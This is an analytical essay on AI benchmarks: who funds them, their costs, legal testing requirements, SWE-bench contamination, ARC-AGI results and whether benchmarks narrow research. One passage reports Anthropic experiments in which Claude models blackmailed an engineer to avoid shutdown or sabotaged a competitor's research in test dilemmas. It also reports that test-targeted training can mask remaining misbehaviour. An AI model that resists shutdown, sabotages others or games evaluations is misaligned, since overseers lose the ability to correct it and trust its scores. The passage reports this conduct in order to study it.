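OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath is one example of a developer paying for a test it will use to advertise. Philanthropists pay for other tests. Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding from OpenAI* described Epoch at the time as funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Some philanthropists fund tests meant to warn of danger, but a company can use the same tests to improve its models. Several commenters on Meemi's post thought this had happened with FrontierMath, some of whose contributors had probably hoped to help the public see dangerous progress coming.

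Commercial evaluators need to keep their customers, whose models they may also rank, as Scale AI does on Humanity's Last Exam. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when a developer pays them or buys other services from them. Some evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independence, covering access to models, payments that depend on the result and when an evaluator should step aside.

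Governments also fund benchmarks, as DARPA did in the 1980s and Britain's AI Security Institute does now, and they too have their own interests. Koch and colleagues found that corporations, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight main face recognition datasets. These funders may care more about identifying people than about privacy. One of the four datasets, MS-Celeb-1M, was withdrawn after a dispute over privacy.

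### The cost of hard questions

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that good tests will become steadily more expensive. In their model, a question's power to separate the best systems is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best systems, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers have been exposed to the question. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability match. As a test saturates, its makers need harder questions that fewer experts can write. The makers also receive only part of the benefit that a good test brings to regulators, buyers and other researchers, so they spend less on it than would be best for society.

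Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that cost rises ever faster with difficulty. In support, they offer data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance from micro1, a company that supplies experts for training and evaluating AI. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. After allowing for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

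This is decent evidence that difficult work pays more on one platform. It does not show that costs have grown, because it does not track the price of a test question over time and the tasks included training as well as evaluation. Micro1 also has a commercial interest in the idea that experts are scarce. And a test can be hard for AI without requiring rare knowledge, as with the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

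Prices for actual benchmarks are harder to find. The prize money for Humanity's Last Exam comes to $200 for each of its 2,500 public questions. One LessWrong commenter estimated from Epoch AI's job advertisements that it pays $300 to $1,000 for a FrontierMath problem. At the top rate, 300 problems would cost $300,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but a lot for a university group. Checking the problems adds to the cost, since Epoch AI says that a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days. In June 2026, it had to correct errors in 42% of the problems.

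### National standards

Companies in China and the West advertise overlapping sets of tests. Baack and colleagues found that AIME 2025 was the third most popular test in both groups, and SWE-bench Verified the fifth. Some preferences differ sharply. For example, MMMU, a test that combines text and images, came second in the West and thirtieth in China.

Governments have more influence when they require testing by law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols, which gives whoever writes the protocols influence over every such model sold in the EU. Until 2025, the United States required some developers to report to the government, and it has otherwise relied on voluntary frameworks.

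China has specified much of the test for generative AI services. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, issued by its national cybersecurity standards committee in 2024, required providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. Providers also needed 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second, so a provider could not pass with a model that refused everything. The requirements became a national standard in November 2025. The first category of unacceptable content is material that violates "core socialist values", so a foreign company must meet a political standard as well as a technical one to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

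### Is the system unjust?

Branford and Kraft argue that this is a structural injustice. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that ordinary rules and habits can oppress people without anyone intending it. Young described five forms of oppression, and Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking. Researchers everywhere work to raise scores, but rich companies get most of the benefit because they can turn the improvements into products (exploitation). People who lack computing power, or who work on languages that the main tests ignore, get little recognition (marginalisation). AI users and even skilled researchers have to accept standards they had no part in setting (powerlessness). The dominant group's outlook comes to seem like a neutral measure of quality (cultural imperialism).

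Branford and Kraft then use the philosopher Maeve McKeown's distinction between structural injustices that nobody is responsible for fixing and avoidable ones, where powerful agents could change the system but don't. They put benchmarking in the second category and conclude that the leading companies bear more responsibility for reform than other researchers do.

Branford and Kraft's two most striking cases do not fit this argument well. Identifiable people agreed to keep FrontierMath's funding secret, and others entered a special version of Llama 4, so these were ordinary misconduct or bad judgement, whatever the incentives behind them. Branford and Kraft also go too far in writing that the FrontierMath deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", given how OpenAI's models did on the held-out problems. The dataset counts are better evidence for a structural problem, since each researcher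 who reused a famous dataset had a sensible reason to do so.

Anyone may publish a benchmark, but Branford and Kraft argue that a test becomes a standard only if it is also visible and linked to what the field already cares about. Ott and colleagues' figures support this, since about half of the benchmarks attracted few later results. However, most new work in any field attracts little attention, and nobody is entitled to have a test adopted. Showing injustice would require cases where a better test lost to a worse one because of who had made it. Koch and colleagues come closest, with researchers who kept borrowing datasets when their own field had made new ones, but they did not establish that the new ones were better.

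Cebrian and colleagues' computer simulation partly supports the reply. In it, even a small flow of new benchmarks stopped any single one from dominating, while discouraging the use of worn-out tests made little difference. However, the simulation doesn't model who makes the benchmarks, so the same few institutions could be producing all of them.

Defenders also point out that open tests have let outsiders win. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes the traditional rule as "anything goes on the training set", with the test set deciding the ranking. A small university team with an unfashionable method won the ImageNet contest under that rule in 2012. It would have had to persuade its rivals first under DARPA's earlier system, in which reputation largely decided who received money. Benchmarks can therefore reduce the advantage of established groups, a point that Branford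 and Kraft do not sufficiently acknowledge.

That advantage has since returned in another form, because few outsiders can now afford to train a model that would lead a ranking. Getting rid of the benchmarks would not make training cheaper, and small groups would then have to win attention through reputation or marketing, where large companies have an even greater advantage.

Branford and Kraft have a stronger case when they say that much of the unfairness is avoidable. OpenAI could have let Epoch name its sponsor in November 2024, and Epoch could have refused to give one competitor a private copy of the test. Both changes would have been easy to make, and people who reject the rest of the argument could still support them.

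## How do benchmarks steer what is funded and built?

The people who control a popular benchmark have power over other people's work only if someone acts on the scores. Reviewers, research managers, investors, prize committees and regulators sometimes do, but it is harder to show that they would have acted differently without the benchmark. The best evidence comes from experiments and from companies' own accounts of their decisions. Much of the other evidence shows only that a benchmark and a trend appeared at about the same time.

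*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) compares AI research to a sport, in which people compete for recognition under standard rules. Standard courts let a basketball league compare a win in Toronto with one in New Orleans, and shared datasets let researchers compare results from different AI laboratories. But athletes also practise whatever scores points, and AI developers may likewise focus on whatever raises their benchmark scores.

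### Papers and grants

Academic researchers need to publish, and Koch and Peterson found that the leading venues came to expect a state-of-the-art score. Orr and Kang describe how a dataset becomes the standard for such scores. A team picks it, perhaps only because it is available, and builds a successful model. Later teams have to use the same dataset to show they have done better, and reviewers start to treat its wide use as a sign of quality. Researchers who build a better dataset often still have to present it alongside the old one.

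Shared datasets caught on because they let researchers check each other's claims. In the 1960s, one method of reading handwritten characters was 78.4% accurate according to its inventors but only 19.6% on the shared data from Bell Labs. Bill Highleyman, who had made that dataset, warned that it was an "incomplete" and "temporary" standard, but researchers used it anyway, partly because it was available.

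These histories and interviews are good evidence that researchers felt pressure to report high scores. They don't show how many papers reviewers rejected for lacking high scores, or what researchers would otherwise have worked on. Comparing papers that narrowly beat a record with papers that narrowly missed it would help. The two groups should be similar in quality, so if reviewers accepted far more of the first group, the record itself would probably be the reason.

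Tests affected grants most openly at DARPA, which expected the speech researchers it funded to take part in its contests. Some resented this, and one compared it to "being in first grade again". Yet Orr and Kang note that some laboratories took part without DARPA money, so funding cannot have been the only reason to do so.

### Targets inside laboratories

In *State-of-the-Art*, a commentary in *Digital Society*, Campolo (2025) asks why researchers who had resented DARPA's tests soon began testing themselves constantly. He quotes the linguist Mark Liberman, who likened the cycle of training and testing to a "gambling game" and called it "addictive". A researcher changes a model, runs the test and learns at once whether the score has gone up.

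Campolo also hypothesizes that benchmarks quiet disputes, an effect he calls "normalizing research". AI researchers have long disagreed fiercely about theory, and a benchmark lets them set those disagreements aside and compete for the best score. DARPA's speech contests fit this description. Campolo acknowledges that scores alone cannot explain why a community chose one benchmark over another.

Companies rarely publish the targets they set for their own teams, but OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one use of a benchmark in the company's decisions. It explains that the ability to complete software engineering tasks was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A test of software repair therefore became relevant to safety decisions as well as product development. This is direct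 evidence that the test had an official role, but not that a score ever delayed a release.

### SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-bench as an academic project in 2023, when the best model they tested, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems. Each problem comes from a fault that programmers had already repaired in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the fault and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write its own repair. It gets credit only if its code passes all the hidden tests, which check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

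Some of these tests rejected correct repairs, and some descriptions were too vague to act on. OpenAI therefore had 1,699 of the problems each reviewed by three software engineers, and in August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Baack and colleagues ranked SWE-bench Verified seventh among the benchmarks that developers advertised in 2025, and fourth for models whose weights the developers keep private.

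It is hard to say how much SWE-bench turned AI companies towards programming, because programmers were willing to pay for AI help and companies would have worked on programming tools anyway. The benchmark's influence would be clearer if models had improved faster at repairing Python code, which SWE-bench tests, than at equally valuable software work that no popular benchmark covered.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

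They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to write. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems o3 struggled with, and amounts to about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. If those problems were impossible to solve without inside knowledge and the rest were sound, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, not far above the record at the time.

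OpenAI's other reason was contamination. The projects are public, so models had probably seen the original repairs in training. To test what they had memorised, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original repair or specific wording for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that was not in the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

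OpenAI concluded that a higher score on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflects a meaningful improvement in real software work. The audit supports this for small gains near the top of the scale. It does not show how many points contamination had added, because OpenAI published examples rather than the share of problems each model had memorised. OpenAI's criticism is more credible because it had created this version of the test, although it was also advising competitors to stop publicising their scores. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page keeps the results but labels the benchmark "Flawed".

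Criticism from outsiders may have less effect. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in that year's launch announcements came after this report, and Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism does little to reduce a benchmark's popularity. But the exam was new in 2025 and still gaining users, so its use might have grown even faster without the criticism.

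### Training on cases like the test

A developer who wants a higher score can train a model on tasks that resemble the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report controlled experiments at Anthropic on the effects of such training. They used tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could misbehave, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown or sabotaging a competitor's research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

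The team first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits covering other situations.

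The team then tried conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. These looked much less like the test, since the model was not in the dilemma and could not act. Yet 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such advice lowered the test's misbehaviour rate as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas had, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

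Training on explanations of the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. In one experiment it reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither kind of text closely resembled the test.

The team trained copies of the same model on different data, so there is good evidence that the data caused the differences in behaviour. The experiments show that a developer can greatly improve a test score without a matching improvement elsewhere, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that this makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect. The experiments do not show how often companies do this, but the team called training on test-like cases "an obvious first step", and Anthropic used such data in two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

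The results concern ethical behaviour in older Claude models, so they may not hold for mathematics or programming. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that competition on ImageNet supported real improvements for nearly a decade. One likely reason is that ImageNet's competitors all trained on the same images, whereas developers now choose their own training data.

### Launch announcements and investors

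When Google introduced its Gemini models in 2023, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the record on 30. Orr and Kang expected that later developers would have to use the same tests to claim progress. Baack and colleagues' data from 2025 partly support this. In their data, 74.5% of launch announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge.

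In this way, a test can acquire a purpose its makers did not intend. Researchers made GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, to study how people could supervise an AI system on questions they couldn't answer themselves. It became the second most popular benchmark in the announcements, where developers used it to advertise their models' knowledge.

In their announcements during 2025, developers gave less space to mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and more to tests of agents. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the study first appeared that year. OpenAI featured 10 benchmarks that it had made itself. The tests may have encouraged companies to build agents, but companies already building agents would also have wanted tests to show them off. The announcements are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

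The evidence on investment is weaker still. Orr and Kang argue that companies use scores to attract "hype, interest, and investment", and cite a headline about GPT-4 beating 90% of people in an exam. The headline is evidence of how companies and journalists present scores, but not of how investors use them. Buyers have certainly used benchmarks for a long time. Campolo describes how customers in the 1960s used standard tests to justify spending large sums on computers.

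Campolo suggests that a series of rising scores also leads people to expect that small, regular gains will continue. He calls this "extrapolation". When a test saturates, researchers release a harder one, and scores start climbing again. Such expectations could matter a lot to investors, because a company that builds a data centre is betting on models that do not exist yet. But Campolo offers no data on investors, and recent progress has not always been so regular. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to over 60% in about six months.

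A more convincing study would look at companies whose leaderboard rank changed because someone corrected the scoring. If investors responded to the correction, they must have cared about the ranking itself, since the models had not changed.

### Prizes

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could make its predictions of customers' film ratings 10% more accurate. It released about 100 million ratings from 480,189 customers and held back others for testing. According to Orr and Kang, more than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. Researchers outside large companies rarely had access to so much data, so they came for the dataset as well as the money.

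A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached the target in June 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the winning system, because its engineers decided the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. The company had also started streaming films in 2007, so it could now see what people watched and when they stopped, which was more useful than their ratings.

The contest is strong evidence that a prize can direct effort, as thousands of people would hardly have worked on Netflix's ratings without it. It also shows how people can keep working towards a fixed target after it is no longer needed. But Orr and Kang's account makes the contest sound more wasteful than it was. Two Netflix engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, wrote in 2012 that the company had put two algorithms from an earlier stage of the contest into use.

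### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to change what AI researchers were working on. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected that the field rewarded skill at particular tasks. A developer can obtain such skill with enough training data, as a chess program does by playing millions of games. He proposed to define intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without some of its weights, his formula is roughly

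intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

By this definition, a system that reaches a given level at a new game after 10 rounds is more intelligent than one that starts with the same knowledge and needs 10,000. The definition is a value judgement as well as a theory, since a company that wants its invoices processed may not care how many examples the software needed.

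The first version, ARC-AGI-1, consisted of puzzles with coloured grids. A system sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only tasks that at least two untrained members of the public had solved. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games without instructions.

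Since 2024, ARC Prize has run annual contests with cash prizes. In 2025 it received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, about the same as the year before, while paper submissions rose from 47 to 90. Winners had to keep costs low and share their methods. The best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task, while the best commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, although on a different set of tasks. In 2026 ARC Prize added payments midway through the contest to encourage new open-source ideas. The first, of $37,500, went to three teams led by Tufa Labs, whose small language model plays each game by writing and running code.

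The prizes clearly attracted work that people designed for these tests. It is less clear that they changed the direction of the large laboratories, whose scores rose very quickly:

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, with a very large computing budget | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
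| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the November results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The two setups exist because of a dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the official setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the test itself with software that kept the reasoning and summarised older material, and argued that a benchmark always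 measures a model together with its technical setup. ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for everyone to keep the comparison fair.

ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results on two setups. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, across six levels of reasoning effort, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. It seems that Astra could work out nearly all the games, and that much of its difficulty on the standard setup was keeping track of what it had learned.

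The two setups serve different purposes, as ARC Prize explains in its testing policy, and neither score is the model's true ability. A researcher comparing models from several companies needs the standard setup, while a customer who will use OpenAI's software may care more about the adapted one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI relied on the 99.9% score when it declared the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed on the standard setup, and had said beforehand that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

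The choice of setup also determines which improvements can still raise the score. A laboratory that uses the adapted score has nothing left to gain on ARC-AGI-3, while one that uses the standard score could try to gain another 30 points by training models to take better notes. That training would be useful if it helped models with other long tasks, but it might be wasted if commercial systems already preserve the models' reasoning.

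ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of Chollet's definition. It rewards systems for using few actions, and on the adapted setup Astra needed fewer than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize based the comparison on about 500 members of the public. But Chollet's formula also counts the knowledge and experience a system has before the test, and Astra's training gave it far more text than any person has read. Its score shows that it learns new games efficiently after this training, but not that the training and learning together were efficient.

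### Famous problems in mathematics

AI companies have also begun to use unsolved mathematical problems as benchmarks. No model can have memorised the answer to such a problem, experts or computers can often check the proof, and a success produces new mathematics as well as a score. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven that carry a $1 million prize.

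Later that week, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, objected to this use of problems. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because a person could hardly do it without new ideas, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and teach. An AI system, they say, can produce the proof without anyone understanding it.

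The declaration also objects to the speed of the race. Companies announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. Someone then has to do this work, and students may lose problems that could have helped them develop their skills. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He failed, but the attempt led him to discover a pattern in the differences between successive powers. Although Gowers did not sign the declaration, his story shows what people can learn from a famous problem without solving it.

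In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is what matters but argues that mathematicians have changed their idea of it before. For instance, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Communities of mathematicians could learn to interpret AI proofs in the same way. The economist Joshua Gans points out in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that mathematicians themselves chose the million-dollar problems because they wanted people to concentrate on them.

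Gans's point weakens any suggestion that outsiders imposed this contest on mathematics. It doesn't answer the medallists' main argument, because the prizes date from a time when a solution almost guaranteed that somebody had understood something. The declaration, which had more than 7,000 signatures by 18 September, is based on experience and contains no data on students or on how well mathematicians have absorbed AI proofs. Its signatories know better than anyone how their field develops ideas, but they also have a stake in how it awards credit.

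Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that academic credit be given for a "motivated explanation" that helps people understand, much as mathematicians have given it for new proofs. This would reward people for explaining what AI systems have proved. AI companies could help by publishing a careful account with each solution, and the main drawback for them would be losing time in their race with one another.

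### The EU AI Act

Law can require developers to run tests that would otherwise be optional. The European Union's AI Act does this in three places, one of which is Article 15, on high-risk systems such as software for selecting job applicants. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The European Commission must work with bodies that specialise in measurement and benchmarking to encourage the development of suitable benchmarks, but the Act itself names none and sets no pass mark.

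Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which officials can assess with benchmarks and other tools. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The amount of computation therefore determines the classification in most cases, since it is much easier to measure than capability. Benchmarks matter more when the Commission wants to include a model below the threshold, or when a developer argues that its model should be exempt.

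Once a model is in this category, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The developer must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model behave dangerously. Other duties include reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from cyberattacks. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

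These articles give developers a legal reason to pay for evaluation, which is firmer evidence of influence than a benchmark's popularity. The duty to test does not show whether developers will also build safer models. Developers normally want high scores, but Article 51 may give some of them a reason to prefer test conditions that make a model look weak. Under that article, a high score could subject a model to the stricter rules even if it is below the computing threshold. The two ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, show how much the choice of conditions could matter.

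## Have benchmarks narrowed AI research?

If benchmarks steer what people work on, they may also reduce the variety of ideas they try. Koch and Peterson argue that this has happened in AI. They call the field since 2012 an "epistemic monoculture", comparing it to farming a single crop, which produces large harvests but reduces biodiversity. The dominant approach in AI is deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and above all the practice of making those networks bigger.

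### From one metric to one method

Koch and Peterson argue that AI research began to narrow when the field settled on one metric. Researchers in most sciences judge a new idea by several qualities, including simplicity, explanatory power and accuracy, but benchmarks mostly reward accuracy. When researchers need a record score to publish, their safest choice is to make a small change to the method that holds the record. Developing a different method could take years, and they would have nothing to publish until it caught up.

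After AlexNet's win in 2012, the most reliable way to raise a score was to build a larger network and train it on more data. Neural networks gained much more from extra data and graphics processors than rival methods did, which gave an advantage to companies that could afford both. Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion. Koch and Peterson argue that companies prefer predictable returns and therefore kept enlarging networks instead of looking for alternatives. Universities came to depend on the same companies for money, data and computing power.

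The interviews support this account's claims about motives. A principal scientist at Apple called adding data and computing power the "path of least resistance", because it guarantees some improvement while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. François Chollet, the designer of ARC-AGI, expected researchers to explore new directions only when the current approach stopped producing gains. The interviewees knew how companies made decisions, but they could not know whether another approach would have worked. Chollet also guessed that training runs costing $10 billion might make models 20% better. The rapid rise in scores on his own ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 makes that look too pessimistic, although the scores don't show how much of the gain came from scale.

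*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a similar pressure in peer review. Reviewers tend to take large models and elaborate experiments as signs of depth, a tendency Diaz-Rodriguez calls a "complexity premium". A small group with a simple idea may have to pay for large experiments before reviewers take the idea seriously.

The main difficulty for the monoculture thesis is that benchmarks already dominated in the 1990s and 2000s, when researchers used a wide range of methods, including decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks. Koch and Peterson explain this partly by the limited data and computers of the time, which kept any one method from performing far better than the others. Standards other than accuracy also still mattered. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which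 rewarded methods that learned from little data, and under the leading mathematical theories a good method was efficient or simple as well as accurate.

Those standards weakened as networks grew. In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used an award speech at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to compare deep learning to alchemy, because nobody could explain why it worked. Yann LeCun replied that refusing to use a successful method because it lacked a theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

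Benchmarks therefore produced a monoculture only in combination with a method that kept improving as people spent more on it. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the history, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were best at, while the networks' opacity made them harder to judge in any other way. This account is more plausible than a causal chain that starts with benchmarks, because it allows benchmarks and large networks to have strengthened each other.

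### What the publication counts show

Koch and Peterson checked their history against data by searching their collection of papers from 14 leading publication venues for keywords belonging to five approaches. They estimated how fast researchers published on each approach from 1993 to 2018. Publications on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while those on the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

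They treat the flat counts as a decline because the number of AI papers was growing exponentially. If a method accounts for 200 of 1,000 papers one year and 200 of 5,000 some years later, its share has dropped from 20% to 4%. A new student is then much less likely to come across it, and a specialist in it will probably have more trouble finding a job.

Researchers are still publishing as many papers on older AI methods as before. Koch and Peterson say that deep learning grew at the expense of other research, but a steady number of papers doesn't show this. Deep learning may have attracted people and money that would otherwise have gone to something outside AI. Following individual careers would give better evidence, because it would show whether specialists in the older methods switched to neural networks and whether anyone replaced them.

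Figures for a method's share of papers have a similar limitation. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reports that deep learning's share of AI papers has quadrupled since 2012 while the share using statistical methods has halved. If the total number of papers more than doubled over the same period, the number using statistical methods still rose.

The label "deep learning" also covers a lot of variety. Researchers designed the U-Net network in 2015 to mark out structures in medical images, and others adapted it in 2020 to generate pictures by gradually removing noise. A count of papers by approach would put both uses under deep learning.

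### Have the topics narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the variety of topics in AI preprints, papers that researchers post online before or without formal review. An algorithm grouped words that tended to appear in the same abstracts, which gave 557 usable topics. The team then calculated diversity in several ways. One of them, the Rao-Stirling index, is in essence

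D = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of research on topic i and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is larger when the two rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose a field divides its work equally between computer vision and logic, at a distance of 0.8. Its diversity is 0.4. If vision grows to 90% of the work, diversity falls to 0.144. It would fall even lower, to 0.1, if the field kept an equal split but replaced logic with a topic only 0.2 away from vision.

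By this index, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. A measure of how evenly research was spread over topics gave almost the same result. A third measure, which adds up the distances between topics and ignores the size of each topic, levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different method of selecting AI papers, a different topic algorithm and equal numbers of papers from each year. They again found growth followed by stagnation, with some decline on certain measures.

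Topics therefore became more varied while deep learning was taking over. This is compatible with a monoculture of methods, because researchers were applying neural networks to many new subjects. But it counts against the claim that AI research as a whole has narrowed since 2012. "Stagnated" is a better description of the variety of topics, but only from 2017 to August 2020, when the data end.

Papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest on every measure when the team compared random samples of 1,000. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and graphics processors, while academics did relatively more on medicine, law and ethics. The difference was less clear when the team compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each published. On the two measures that account for how work is spread over topics, all twelve estimates were lower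 for companies, but only three of the differences were clearly distinguishable from zero. The narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for individual organisations were very uncertain.

Klinger and colleagues attribute the risk of narrowing mainly to economic forces, such as the tendency of a popular technology to attract more investment, tools and trained people. They did not measure the use of benchmarks, so their data cannot show whether benchmarks also contributed.

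### Tests that suit the winner

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, explain how a method and a test can strengthen each other. Suppose method A gets 70% of its answers right and method B gets 60% after training on 1,000 images, but A gets 80% and B gets 95% after training on a million. Choosing the size of the dataset then determines which method wins.

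Neural networks generally behave like method B. When they outperform other methods on a large dataset, researchers come to regard large datasets as the right way to test everything. They collect more data, write software for neural networks and buy suitable chips. These investments improve the networks and make them easier to use, so more researchers adopt them and test models under the same conditions.

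The reaction to ImageNet is the main evidence for this loop. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four computer vision contests with neural networks between May 2011 and September 2012, shortly before AlexNet's victory, but those wins had much less effect on the field. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size was an important difference. In 2010 an older contest, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 images in 20 categories, while ImageNet had about 1.46 million in 1,000. Sceptics had asked why anyone would want thousands of categories when computers could not yet recognise one object well. After 2012 researchers took the value of large datasets for granted. The computing power behind leading results, which had been doubling about every two years, began doubling every three and a half months.

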